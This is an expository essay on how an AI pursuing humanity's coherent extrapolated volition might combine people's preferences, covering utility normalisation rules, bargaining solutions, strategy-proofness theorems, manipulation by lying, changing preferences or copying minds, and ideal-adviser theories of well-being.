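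Something similar can happen with people. Suppose Ida cares only about whether the church clock chimes at night, and half of the AI's policies let it chime. Everyone else prefers silence, but this preference is only a millionth as strong as their preference for the AI's best policy over its worst. Under min-max, more than a million of them would have to object to outweigh Ida. Her utilities are all 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5. Other people's might have a standard deviation of 0.05 if they find most policies middling. Variance normalisation would then increase their weight tenfold relative to hers, so just over 100,000 objectors would be enough. This is an improvement, but Ida would still have a lot of influence over the clock.

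MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first treats a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each policy. Ana is at (10, 2, 0, 0). A person who is indifferent between all policies has equal coordinates and no influence, so one can measure Ana's influence by her distance from the nearest such point, (3, 3, 3, 3). By Pythagoras's theorem, this distance is √(7² + 1² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 8.25, twice her standard deviation. With *n* policies, the distance is √*n* times the standard deviation, so giving everyone the same distance gives everyone the same variance.

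But there are other ways to measure distance. If we add up the differences in each coordinate instead of squaring them, the argument supports a rule based on the average distance from the median policy. If we count only the largest difference, it supports min-max. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the ordinary Euclidean distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it is not obviously the right one.

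The second argument is based on voting power, a voter's chance of changing the result when we know nothing about how others will vote. Suppose the AI has added up the wishes of a population and then gives Ana a little extra weight. This changes the ranking of two policies only if they were nearly tied. A larger gap between Ana's utilities for the two policies lets her break a wider range of near-ties, so her chance of changing the ranking is proportional to that gap. Giving everyone the same chance leads to mean difference normalisation.

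However, Ana gains more from changing the result when the gap is large. Her expected gain is her chance of success multiplied by what she gains from it, which gives the square of the gap. The average squared gap between two random policies is twice the variance, so giving everyone the same expected gain leads to variance normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues find this second version more natural, and variance is the only rule that both arguments can support.

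The proof needs strong assumptions of ignorance. Before Ana's weight changes, every policy must have the same chance of being popular, and almost any pattern of totals must be possible. But Armstrong's AI has already predicted what everybody wants. If it knows that P and Q are nearly tied and nothing else is close, Ana's opinion of S doesn't affect her power to change the result. The argument better suits people who must agree on a rule before they know what the others want.

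Normalising also requires choosing which options to include. MacAskill and colleagues reject normalising separately for each decision, because this can produce cycles. When a decision has only two options, every rule of this kind amounts to a majority vote, and majorities can form a cycle, as the three criteria for ranking universities did. The solution is to use one scale for all the decisions that might arise. Armstrong's model already does this, because a policy covers every situation the AI might meet.

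### The random dictator

By 2019 Armstrong had doubts about the random policy itself. If the AI acts by typing, random typing will produce an option that needs one character far more often than one that needs two. An option that leads to twenty further choices might count once or twenty times. A random policy will also include many actions nobody would consider sensible.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he proposed choosing a person at random and letting the AI do exactly what that person wants. This *random dictator* replaces the random policy in the mean-max formula:

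*v*ᵢ(*π*) = *u*ᵢ(*π*) / (maxᵢ − *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the expected utility that person *i* gets from the random dictator.

If Ana and Ben are equally likely to be the dictator, the AI is equally likely to carry out P or Q. This gives Ana an average of 6, which is 4 below her best, and Ben an average of 6.5, which is 3.5 below his. Dividing each person's utilities by that distance means that moving from P to Q lowers Ana's score by 8/4 = 2 and raises Ben's by 7/3.5 = 2, so the two policies tie. Two equally weighted people always tie in this way, because each person's distance is half the gap between their utilities for the two favourites. The rule is more useful when there is a compromise. If the AI discovered a policy worth 7 to both of them, it would score 7/4 + 7/3.5 = 3.75, while P and Q score 3.36 each. The new policy would not change the scale, because it is nobody's favourite. Duplicates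 and useless options like S do not change it either.

One reader pointed out that a random dictator never chooses an option that is everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied that the random dictator is only used to set the scale. Suppose each of ten people gets 1 from a different favourite, 0 from the other nine favourites and 0.5 from a shared compromise. Everyone's distance is then 0.9, so the ten scales are the same. The compromise gets a total of 10 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 5.6, compared with 1.1 for any favourite.

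Armstrong also found a serious fault, which he called double counting. Suppose nine people want X and a tenth wants Y, and each side finds the other's choice worthless. The random dictator picks X 90% of the time, so its expected result is 0.1 below the best outcome for each of the nine and 0.9 below it for the tenth. Each of the nine therefore gets nine times the tenth person's weight, and because there are nine of them, X beats Y by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Now suppose there is also a compromise worth 0.98 to each of the nine and 1 to the tenth. An ordinary sum would favour the compromise, but on the random dictator scale X beats it, because a 2% loss to the majority outweighs everything the tenth person could gain. Armstrong considered some corrections, but they made the result jump when the probabilities changed slightly, and he wasn't sure how much the problem mattered.

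The economist Uzi Segal had used dictators differently in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000), which gives axioms under which the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility they could get from society's resources. If Ana and Ben each care only about their own share, and having nothing counts as zero, then giving everything to Ana scores the same as giving everything to Ben. This scale sets a person's zero at having nothing instead of at what other dictators would give them, so being in the majority does not increase anyone's weight.

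Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, raised a difficulty for scales that rest on expected utilities. Suppose Max wants as many happy people as possible, and the AI thinks there is a 99% chance that the universe has room for one unit of happy people and a 1% chance that it has room for a million units. At best, Max can expect about 10,000 units, so the AI divides his utilities by about that much. If the universe turns out to be large, filling it scores 100, and Max's wishes override almost anyone's. If it turns out to be small, filling it scores 0.0001, and his wishes count for almost nothing. Armstrong suggested using a separate scale for each possible size, but noticed that views like Max's would then get less weight per happy person in a large universe than in a small one, and said he would have to think more. Min-max has the same problem, since it also relies on expected utilities.

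### Bargaining

Maximising a sum of normalised utilities can leave an agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two agents who choose one action each. If both act for themselves, each gets 0. If the first helps the second, the first gets −1 and the second gets 3. The other two outcomes give them −3 and −1, or −4 and 2. Both agents' utilities have the same variance, so variance normalisation weights them equally, and the sum is highest, at 2, when the first agent helps. The first agent would do better to refuse. Min-max normalisation leads to the same outcome, because both agents' utilities have a range of 4.

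Bargaining theory avoids this with a *default point*, the outcome that holds if no agreement is reached. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950, considers only outcomes that leave nobody below their default and maximises the product of everyone's gains. It needs no normalisation, because doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest. If S is the default for Ana and Ben, P gives a product of 10 × 3 = 30 and Q gives 2 × 10 = 20. A lottery with a 41% chance of Q and P otherwise gives a higher product of 39.4, since Ana expects 6.7 and Ben 5.9.

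The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* of 1975 gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. Ana and Ben could each gain at most 10, so the solution raises the chance of Q to 47%, and each expects 6.3.

Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* considers solutions that don't depend on the units of each person's utility, treat the parties alike and leave no outcome that would be better for everyone. Of these, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic, meaning roughly that new opportunities never make the person who has them worse off. Removing a rejected option other than the default therefore doesn't change the result of Nash's solution, a property that none of the normalised sums in this search had. The result does depend on the default, so if S were impossible,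 Ana and Ben would need a new default and the result might change.

A planner who prefers the lottery to both P and Q also gives up independence, as with the coin toss in Harsanyi's theorem. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) requires that a lottery never be better than all of its options or worse than all of them. Neither bargaining solution satisfies these conditions. Together with some standard axioms, the conditions lead back to the sum of utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. So we can have independence of irrelevant alternatives or the group-level independence that Harsanyi's theorem requires, but not both.

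Armstrong disliked both bargaining solutions. He thought the product of utilities in Nash's solution made no intrinsic sense, and that Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution achieved fairness by accepting lower expected gains. Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, partly because a simple model of haggling supports it. If two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse, the agreement approaches Nash's solution as that risk approaches zero.

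He also gives an example that matters for large groups. Three people have to share a surplus worth 1, but the first two have the same goals, so whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution splits the surplus equally between the shared goal and the third person's, as if the first two were one person. Nash's product includes the shared gain twice, so the shared goal gets two thirds.

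Both solutions protect each person from ending up worse off than under the default, and this is the greatest obstacle to using them for an AI that acts for everyone. Among billions of people, there will be someone who prefers the present to any change. If the present is the default, neither solution can change anything, because any change would leave that person worse off. Under a normalised sum, other people's preferences can outweigh that person's.

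### Giving weight to power

The choice of default also determines how much a person's power affects the outcome. Suppose Ben can bring about R without Ana's help, so R is the default. R gives him 9, and he will accept nothing less. Nash's solution is then Q for certain, although Ana would much prefer P.

Armstrong wanted a rule that would take account of power in this way but still add utilities. He imagined a galactic republic meeting a slug that owns at most one leaf. If they merged their wishes under min-max, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's output would go towards pleasing the slug, so the republic would never agree. His *Mutual Worth* solution sets a person's utility to 0 at the default and to 1 at what they would get if they controlled everyone's decisions. The republic would gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, so this tiny gain is scaled up to 1, which gives each unit of the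 republic's utility an enormous weight. The slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic, so each unit of its utility gets almost no weight.

If S is the default, the result is the same as under min-max, because S is the worst policy for both Ana and Ben. If R is the default, Ana could gain 10 and Ben only 1, so each of his units counts ten times as much as hers, and Q wins.

In the discussion of *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai found that a slight difference in power can decide who gets all the resources. Suppose Alice has 101 units of some resource, Carol has 100, and each values every additional unit equally. Alice could gain at most 100 units and Carol at most 101, so after normalisation a unit is worth 1/100 to Alice and 1/101 to Carol. Moving any unit from Carol to Alice therefore raises the total utility, and Alice ends up with all 201. If Carol had started with 102 units instead,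 she would have ended up with all 203.

Another reader pointed out that this can give people an incentive to refuse gifts. If somebody offered to give Alice 5 units and Carol 7 before they met, both would be richer, but Carol would then have 107 to Alice's 106 and would take it all, so Alice would have to turn the offer down.

In Wei Dai's other example, the rule rewards people who have little to gain. Alice and Bob each own one unit. Alice values every unit equally, but extra units are worth only a ninth as much to Bob as his first, and he wants no more than 1.9 in total. Controlling Alice would gain him only 0.1 in utility, so the rule multiplies his utilities by ten, and he gets all 1.9 units.

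Armstrong accepted these calculations but replied that they depend on constant values. Any rule that maximises a sum will almost always choose one end of a straight line of possible outcomes, but such lines should be short and rare in real bargains, because most goods become less valuable the more of them one has. He also argued that people who do not yet know whom they will meet should accept the risk, because they can expect to win about as often as they lose, and maximising the sum gains more in total than equalising shares. Critics objected that people usually have some idea of how powerful they are, and that the argument adds numbers from bargains with different scales.

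*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) proves that, over a random series of bargains, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and maximising their sum gives everyone the highest expected utility of any solution that doesn't depend on the units of utility. The result depends on how the bargains arise, so it gives little reassurance to someone who can foresee losing out every time.

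It is doubtful that power should count at all in a model of what humanity wants. Armstrong favoured the republic partly because it already combined the preferences of many individuals, who together should not get the same weight as one slug. In his 2011 model, everyone is one individual, so that reason does not apply. The remaining reason to count power is that powerful people may refuse to cooperate with an AI that ignores it. That is a reason to make concessions to them, but it does not show that their wishes matter more.

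### A common resource as the unit

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the AI could scale everyone's utilities so that one more dollar is worth the same to each person. An advantage is that the scale would depend on small changes close to the present, not on tortures or utopias that will never happen. Most real decisions also concern small changes.

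Normalising utilities so that a dollar is worth the same to everyone causes problems when some people care little about money. If a dollar is worth almost nothing to a hermit, the AI must multiply all his utilities by an enormous number to make it worth as much to him as to anyone else. Christiano proposed replacing the dollar with a small fraction of everything a person owns, which would make such cases rarer.

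Christiano then noticed a worse fault, which he called a sign error. He had reasoned as if becoming better off would reduce a person's weight, but it increases it. Suppose Ana's utility is the logarithm of the money the AI spends on her. At $1,000, another dollar is worth 1/1,000 to her, so the AI multiplies her utilities by 1,000. At $100, another dollar is worth 1/100, so it multiplies them by only 100. Spending less on Ana therefore lowers her weight, which gives the AI a reason to spend still less. If the AI keeps updating the scale, she can end up with nothing.

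He had made the same mistake in another proposal, which normalised each person's utility by the gap between their best policy and the policy the AI actually follows. If someone already gets nearly everything they want, this gap is very small, so their utility gets a huge weight. This is a more extreme form of the double counting that occurs with the random dictator.

Christiano also questioned whether anyone has to choose a scale yet. Someone torn between five moral theories could give each a share of their resources for now and leave most of the negotiation until people understand the problem better. He thought we should judge rules by how well they work in the meantime, not by how elegant they are.

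## Misreporting, changing and copying preferences

Every rule so far takes people's utilities as given. But someone who knows how an AI will combine them has a reason to influence which utilities it finds. Lying is the simplest way to do this, but there are others.

### Lying under the min-max rule

Suppose the AI asks Ana and Ben for their utilities instead of predicting them. Ana's true utilities for P, Q, R and S are 10, 2, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 3, 10, 9 and 0. If both are honest, P wins under min-max and Ben gets 3. If Ben instead claims that P is worth less than 2 to him, Q wins and he gets 10. If he claims that P is worth 0, Ana can make P and Q tie by claiming that Q is worth 0 to her.

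| | Total for P | Total for Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.3 | 1.2 | P |
| Ben lies | 1.0 | 1.2 | Q |
| Both lie | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |

In the last row, the AI has learned which of the two policies each person prefers, but not how strongly. If a whole population exaggerated like this, reports would be mostly 0s and 1s, and the sum would just count how many people approve of each policy.

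Lying about preferences doesn't always help. Joel gives the museum 0.8 and the film 1. If he reported 0 for the museum, the hike and the film would tie, and a coin toss between them is worth only 0.5 to him. Mara can't gain by lying either. A liar also has to know roughly what the others will report, or may end up worse off.

### A lie for every fair rule

In the discussion of *CEV-inspired models*, Armstrong wrote that no rule can be both Pareto-optimal and safe from this kind of manipulation. He soon posted a proof consisting of a few diagrams. It covers rules that take two people's stated utilities and return an option or a lottery. He assumes that the result is Pareto-optimal by the stated utilities, and that if those utilities are symmetric between the two people, both get the same utility. He then supposes that neither person can ever gain by lying and derives a contradiction.

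The proof uses two cases with five options each. In the table, Xenia's utility comes first and Yuri's second.

| Option | True utilities, first case | Reports after the lie, both cases | True utilities, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

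In the first case, the true utilities are symmetric, so if both people are honest, the rule has to return B, and each gets 0.95. Now suppose Yuri claims that B is worth only 0.4 to him. Under the reported utilities, the Pareto-optimal results are A, B, C, the lotteries between A and B, and the lotteries between B and C. If the rule returned A or any lottery between A and B, Yuri's true utility would be more than 0.95, because A is worth 1 to him and B is worth 0.95. Since no one can gain by lying, the rule must return B, C or a lottery between them.

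The true utilities in the second case are also symmetric, and honest reports lead to E, which gives each person 0.55. This time Xenia lies, claiming 0.95 for B instead of 0.6, and 0.6 for D instead of 0.4. The reports are now the same as in the first case, so the rule must again return B, C or a lottery between them. Xenia's true utility is 0.6 for B and 1 for C, so by lying she gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

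Any rule that meets Armstrong's conditions therefore rewards either Yuri's lie or Xenia's. Min-max rewards Xenia's. Everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so min-max leaves them unchanged. It picks B, which has the highest reported total, 1.35, and Xenia gets 0.6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, with a default of 0 for both, rewards Yuri's lie. It returns a lottery with an 11/31 chance of A and a 20/31 chance of B, which gives him a true utility of about 0.97. His lie raises his utility by 0.02 and lowers Xenia's by 0.34, from 0.95 to 0.61.

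### What the voting theorems assume

A reader had asked Armstrong whether something like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applied to his model. The theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers voting rules that let voters submit any ranking of the options and then select a single winner without using chance. If more than two options can win, such a rule either has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not assume that the rule is symmetric or Pareto-optimal.

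Gibbard (1977) went on to study lotteries in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Voters submit rankings without ties, and the rule gives each option a probability of winning. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that each depend on one person's ballot and rules that each allow only two possible winners. If there are at least three options, and an option never wins when everyone ranks the same other option above it, a strategy-proof rule has to choose a dictator at random. If the lottery itself must also be Pareto-optimal, the same person has to be dictator every time. Armstrong's symmetry condition excludes a fixed dictator, so his result is close to this last one, but it applies to reported utilities instead of rankings.

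Gibbard's next theorem, in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), lets each person choose from any finite list of moves instead of submitting a ranking. It assumes that there are finitely many people and options, and that everyone, whatever their utilities, has a move that is best however the others act. If people choose only such moves, the rule is again a mixture of one-person and two-option rules. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, note that the theorem does not cover direct reports of utilities, because a utility can take infinitely many values and the proof depends on a finite list. In range voting, voters score each option and the highest total wins. If voters give their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0, the total is Armstrong's sum.

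*Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof of a theorem about reported utilities from an unpublished paper by Hylland. The theorem assumes at least three options, utilities from 0 to 1, a single favourite for each person, and a rule that always selects an option if it is everyone's favourite. Under these assumptions, the only strategy-proof rules choose a dictator at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy-proof substitute for Armstrong's sum would therefore have to use only which option is each person's favourite and ignore how much they like the others, unless it sometimes rejected a policy that everyone liked best.

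### How much a liar can gain

These theorems show that someone can gain by lying in some situation. They do not show how large the gain is, or whether a default point would limit the damage. In bargaining, the default can come from outside, so that nobody's reports affect it. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, explains that his proof still works, because no step depends on where the default is.

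He also found that the possible gain from lying is about as large as it could be. Under Nash's solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, a liar who knows the other person's utilities can get any option that is better than the default for both sides, if the other person is honest. The liar claims that all the other such options are worse for them than the default, which leaves only one. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also depends on the most each side could gain, so there the liar has to adjust a few more numbers.

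Suppose Ana and Ben use Nash's bargaining solution, with S as the default. The solution can choose a lottery between P and Q, so Ben has to exaggerate a lot to get Q for certain.

| Ben's claimed utility for P | Chance of Q | Ana gets | Ben really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 41% | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 63% | 5 | 7.4 |
| −30 | 100% | 2 | 10 |

Ana still gets slightly more than the 0 she would get from S, and she may believe she made a good deal. If R were not available and Ana told the same lie about Q, every lottery between P and Q would appear to leave somebody worse off than under S, so they would end up with S, which both of them like least.

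In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extends the argument to every bargaining rule that depends only on the default and people's utilities. If Ben knows Ana's preferences, he can get any result she could reach with some possible partner by claiming to have that partner's preferences. By agreeing to a rule, Ana only decides which results Ben can choose from. Armstrong leaves open how much a liar could gain with only a rough idea of the other person's preferences, and whether small lies have small effects.

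### A dictator chosen at random

The last argument also explains why choosing a dictator at random is safe from misreporting. Ana is dictator half the time, and if she is honest, the result is then P. Ben's report affects only the other half. He can still choose from a set of possible results, but he gets the best one by naming his real favourite.

The drawback is that the AI ignores compromises. If Mara or Joel is chosen at random to decide, the hike and the film are equally likely, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Both would prefer the museum, which has a utility of 0.6 for her and 0.8 for him, but it is never chosen because neither ranks it first.

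The loss can be much larger with more people. Dutta and his co-authors describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but agree on the second-best option. A random dictator never selects that option. If every voter values it at 0.99, their own favourite at 1 and everyone else's favourite at 0, choosing it would give a total utility of 990, compared with 1 under a random dictator.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen looked for strategy-proof rules that do better. They scored each rule by the share of the highest possible min-max total that it secures in the worst case. With many voters and *m* options, a random dictator secures roughly 1/*m*, or half if there are three options. Their best rule for large *m* picks any option at random with probability three quarters. Otherwise it picks a random voter and then one of that voter's √*m* favourite options. This secures at least 0.37/*m*^(3/4),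 or 0.04% with 10,000 options. The rule avoids Hylland's conclusion only because it often rejects an option that everyone likes best. They also proved that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee 94% of the highest possible total.

Another problem arises when the dictator has several favourites. Ida, who cares only about the church clock, would be equally happy with half of the AI's policies, so the choice among them has to be made some other way. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of breaking such ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even by a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

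One proposal for combining conflicting values is a negotiation that falls back on a randomly chosen dictator if it fails. In a 2023 note on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives great power to people who sincerely want to hurt others. Suppose such people are 1% of the population, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad for everyone else as a good future would be good. The random dictator is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could demand all of the future's resources in exchange for doing no harm, and the others would do better to accept.

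### Changing what one wants

Armstrong's model defends against lies by having the AI predict people's choices instead of asking for reports. *Lying in negotiations* lists this among its remedies, since one can sometimes work out what the other side values from its history, reactions or code. Having many people involved also helps, because it is hard to design one lie that exploits many different people at once.

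Even the hypothetical Ben may choose strategically if he knows that the AI will use his choice to set his weight. The AI can avoid this by predicting what he would do if only the choice itself were at stake.

The AI cannot prevent Ben from really changing his preferences. If he came to dislike P as much as S, the AI would correctly predict this, and Q would win just as if he had lied. By his present standards he would get 10 instead of 3, so he has a reason to change if he can. He would then hate P, but he would never have to put up with it if the AI chose Q.

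One commenter noticed that min-max especially rewards this kind of change. People's preferences get more weight if they care less about the extremes and more about the outcomes they expect to get. In the earlier torture example, Ben's fear of torture widened his utility range to 200, and P won. If he trained himself to fear torture less, so that its utility rose from −190 to −70, his range would shrink to 80. Moving from P to Q would then raise his score by 7/80, or about 0.088. Ana would lose only 0.08, so Q would win.

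Few people can change their own wants that precisely. But they can decide which groups to join and which arguments to avoid, and they have much more influence over their children's wants. A parent who wanted Q could raise a child to want it above all else. Armstrong asked whether his children should benefit if he genetically altered their utility functions in the womb.

### Where preferences come from

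The commenter suspected that every scheme has this weakness if it ignores the causes of people's utility functions. Armstrong liked the suggestion that the AI should take those causes into account. But all preferences have causes, and evolution alone accounts for many of them, so the AI can't discount a preference just because it has a cause.

A narrower proposal in the same discussion would have the AI look for decisions that people made to influence its own later decision, and remove only the effects of those. If Ben learned to hate P because he wanted to win, the AI would use his earlier preferences, but if he came to hate P after reading about it, the new preference would count.

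Armstrong asked how far back the AI would have to look. The person who answered said it should look back far enough to find out whether the expected benefit of having certain values helped to produce them, but admitted that this leaves unclear whose benefit and whose expectations matter. For example, Ben might not benefit at all from what his grandparents planned.

The proposal seems reasonable for adults who change their own preferences on purpose, because they have earlier preferences to return to and little ground for complaint. It is harder to apply to a daughter whom Ben raised to love Q in order to influence the AI's decision. She never wanted anything else, and she is as sincere as a neighbour whose parents taught her to love Q because they thought it was good. Discounting the daughter's preference would reduce her influence because of her father's motives, but counting it would let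 his plan work. Most parents also have mixed motives, so the AI would have to decide how much of an upbringing was meant to influence it.

Armstrong suggested what he called an "easy" alternative. The AI would work out what people would have wanted if they had all believed it was going to choose a dictator at random, then apply a Pareto-optimal rule to those preferences. It wouldn't matter whether real people saw through this, because the AI would use the preferences of the hypothetical people, who had no reason to change theirs. But the AI would have to predict a different history, perhaps over decades, and the people in it might differ from real people in many other ways. People who believed in a random dictator could also still improve their chances of getting what they want by having more children and raising them to share their wishes, since any child might be chosen.

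### Gaining weight through numbers

Ben would not have to lie about his preferences or change them if somebody made a perfect copy of him, with the same utilities.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| First Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

Moving from P to Q still lowers Ana's utility by 0.8, but it now raises the two Bens' combined utility by 1.4, so Q wins even though all three report their preferences honestly. Every rule that adds up normalised utilities and gives each person equal weight is vulnerable to this kind of copying.

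Theorists of online voting study a similar problem, in which one person opens several accounts. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) asks which rules treat all voters alike and all options alike, and never reward people for casting extra votes or staying away. Such a rule can sometimes choose an option entirely at random. The rest of the time, it must draw two options at random, select one if every voter prefers it, and otherwise toss a coin between them. Among billions of people, somebody will disagree about almost any pair, so this is hardly better than ignoring everyone.

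The problem is less severe if extra votes cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) presents a rule that never rewards extra votes and becomes almost certain to select the majority's choice as the number of voters grows. If groups can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule that is safe from them selects the majority's choice much less reliably. The expense of raising a child limits how quickly a family can increase its weight, but copies of a person on a computer might be very cheap.

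### Who counts

Armstrong's sum includes "each existing person". Yudkowsky had likewise written that CEV should begin from the wishes of the billions of people now alive, and that its programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He hoped trillions more would live later, but thought some key decisions rightly belong to the people alive now, as long as later generations can reconsider them.

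Wei Dai posted a story in 2010 about how somebody might exploit this. In 2045, the Singularity Institute is a week away from starting an AI that will carry out humanity's CEV. Its rival Dr. Evil cannot catch up, but he can scan his brain and run it as a computer program. If the program counts as a person, a trillion copies of it would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred, so he compresses the copies, which are nearly identical, and a trillion then take up little more space than one. To make sure they count as separate people, he gives each copy a unique experience.

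One reader objected that the copies would all want to rule the world, so Dr. Evil would only have created a trillion rivals. This is a good point about selfish aims, since making one copy the sole ruler would disappoint all the others. But copying still works when the copies share an aim, as the two Bens share Q.

Several readers wanted to treat similar minds as one. This would make the two Bens count once, and P would win again. But ordinary people who agree with one another would also count for less. Another reader compared the proposal to an election with one vote per party, in which a fringe party would have nearly as much influence as a large one.

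Others suggested weighting people by how much unique experience they have had. If each of Dr. Evil's trillion copies has one minute of unique experience, together they have about 1.9 million years. Eight billion people with an average age of 30 have 240 billion years, so the copies would get less than 0.001% of the weight. Each copy would need about three months of unique experience for the copies to match everyone else, but someone with enough computing power could provide that. The weighting would also count an 80-year-old eight times as much as a child of 10.

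The AI could also include everyone who might have existed, so that making copies would change nothing. Wei Dai replied that this requires a definition that picks out human minds from all possible minds. If the definition is "close enough to a typical human", the result depends on whom the designers consider typical. If they take the average of everyone alive, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his copies.

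A simpler proposal is to count the people alive at some earlier date, such as 2000. Wei Dai asked why that would be fair, since it favours groups that grew quickly during the previous century. The same objection applies to 1900 or any other date. He saw no obvious reason why Dr. Evil's growth would be less legitimate than the earlier growth of various groups.

His question concerns fairness. A past date can prevent cheating even if it is somewhat unfair, because nobody can now change who was alive in 2000, but it would exclude everyone born since. A future date would include them but give people time to make copies. Worse, as another reader noticed, Dr. Evil could increase his share by killing everyone who disagrees with him before that date. The best compromise may be a very recent date that the designers announce only after it has passed, though they would have to keep it secret from everyone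 whose wishes they claim to serve.

One reader thought the problem lay with the world rather than CEV, because if most conscious beings really are copies of Dr. Evil, then what they want really is important. The reply was that creating the copies still harms everyone else, so there is good reason to discourage it. Wei Dai had come to suspect a broader problem, that CEV rests on a mistaken ethical theory, preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Another reader objected that CEV is not an ethical theory of this kind, although it might produce one. Wei Dai answered that CEV and preference utilitarianism still share the two principles his story exploits, giving people what they want and giving each individual equal weight. Armstrong's model relies on both principles, and unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, it applies them without first determining whether people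 want to use them.

Moret proposes a Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would also include the volitions of sentient beings other than humans, because a powerful AI could affect animals and future digital minds as much as it affects us. Armstrong's sum would then give every hen a scale from 0 to 1, like every person, and hens outnumber people. Breeders could give hens' preferences more weight by hatching more hens. Digital minds would be even easier to multiply, and a programmer might also be able to choose their preferences.

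## Fuller models of extrapolation and aggregation

In Armstrong's second step, the AI looks for contradictions between a person's preferences, so the step doesn't help someone who is consistently mistaken. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of a glass of bleach that looks like water. Suppose Otto is thirsty and can have this glass, some milk or nothing. He prefers the glass to the milk and the milk to nothing, and his choices between gambles over the three are just as consistent. The AI finds nothing to repair, so it assigns the bleach a utility of 1 and hands it to him.

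The AI could ask Otto about "a glass of bleach" instead, and he would refuse it. But that question includes the fact he was missing, so the AI would be predicting what he would want if he knew more. Yudkowsky called for this in his 2004 essay, but Armstrong's model leaves it out. Even an accurate description would not correct some mistakes. Joel may be sure a year alone in a lighthouse would be peaceful, when he would be miserable by the second week, and no description of the building and the view would change his mind.

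### Correcting the beliefs or the whole person

In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky outlined a way to help Otto. The AI models how Otto makes decisions, separates his values from his beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own and runs the model again. Suppose water is worth 1 to Otto, milk 0.5, nothing 0 and bleach −10. He is 99% sure that the glass holds water and thinks there is a 1% chance that it holds bleach. Its expected utility for him is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, so he takes it over the milk. The AI knows that the glass holds bleach. With Otto's values and the AI's belief, the glass is worth −10, so milk is the better choice.

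The hard part is separating a person's wants from their errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be done from behaviour alone. Some readers of *CEV-inspired models* would instead have the AI idealise the whole person by bringing a simulated Otto to reflective equilibrium before asking him anything.

Armstrong thought this would be harder. He asked what counts as a reflective equilibrium and what a person would expect theirs to be. The second question matters because he wanted models whose predictions people could work out, and hardly anyone can say what they would think once no further thought could change their mind. Another reader wanted a reliable test of whether a result is a group's CEV. Without one, people would have to trust that the AI is doing what they "really want" even when they don't seem to want it.

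### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have studied this kind of idealisation since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. crazy88's post explains why a simple version fails. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and so would not want to look. In 1986 Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what their informed self would want their actual self to want. Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

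According to Loeb (1995), these theories combine two intuitions. One is that nothing can be good for a person if it has no connection to what could move them. The other is that motives based on full information are better than motives based on ignorance.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable, partly because a person has too many advisers. The ideal version of Mara at 20 may disagree with the ideal version at 60. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a common scale for one person at different times, which is as hard to find as a common scale for Ana and Ben.

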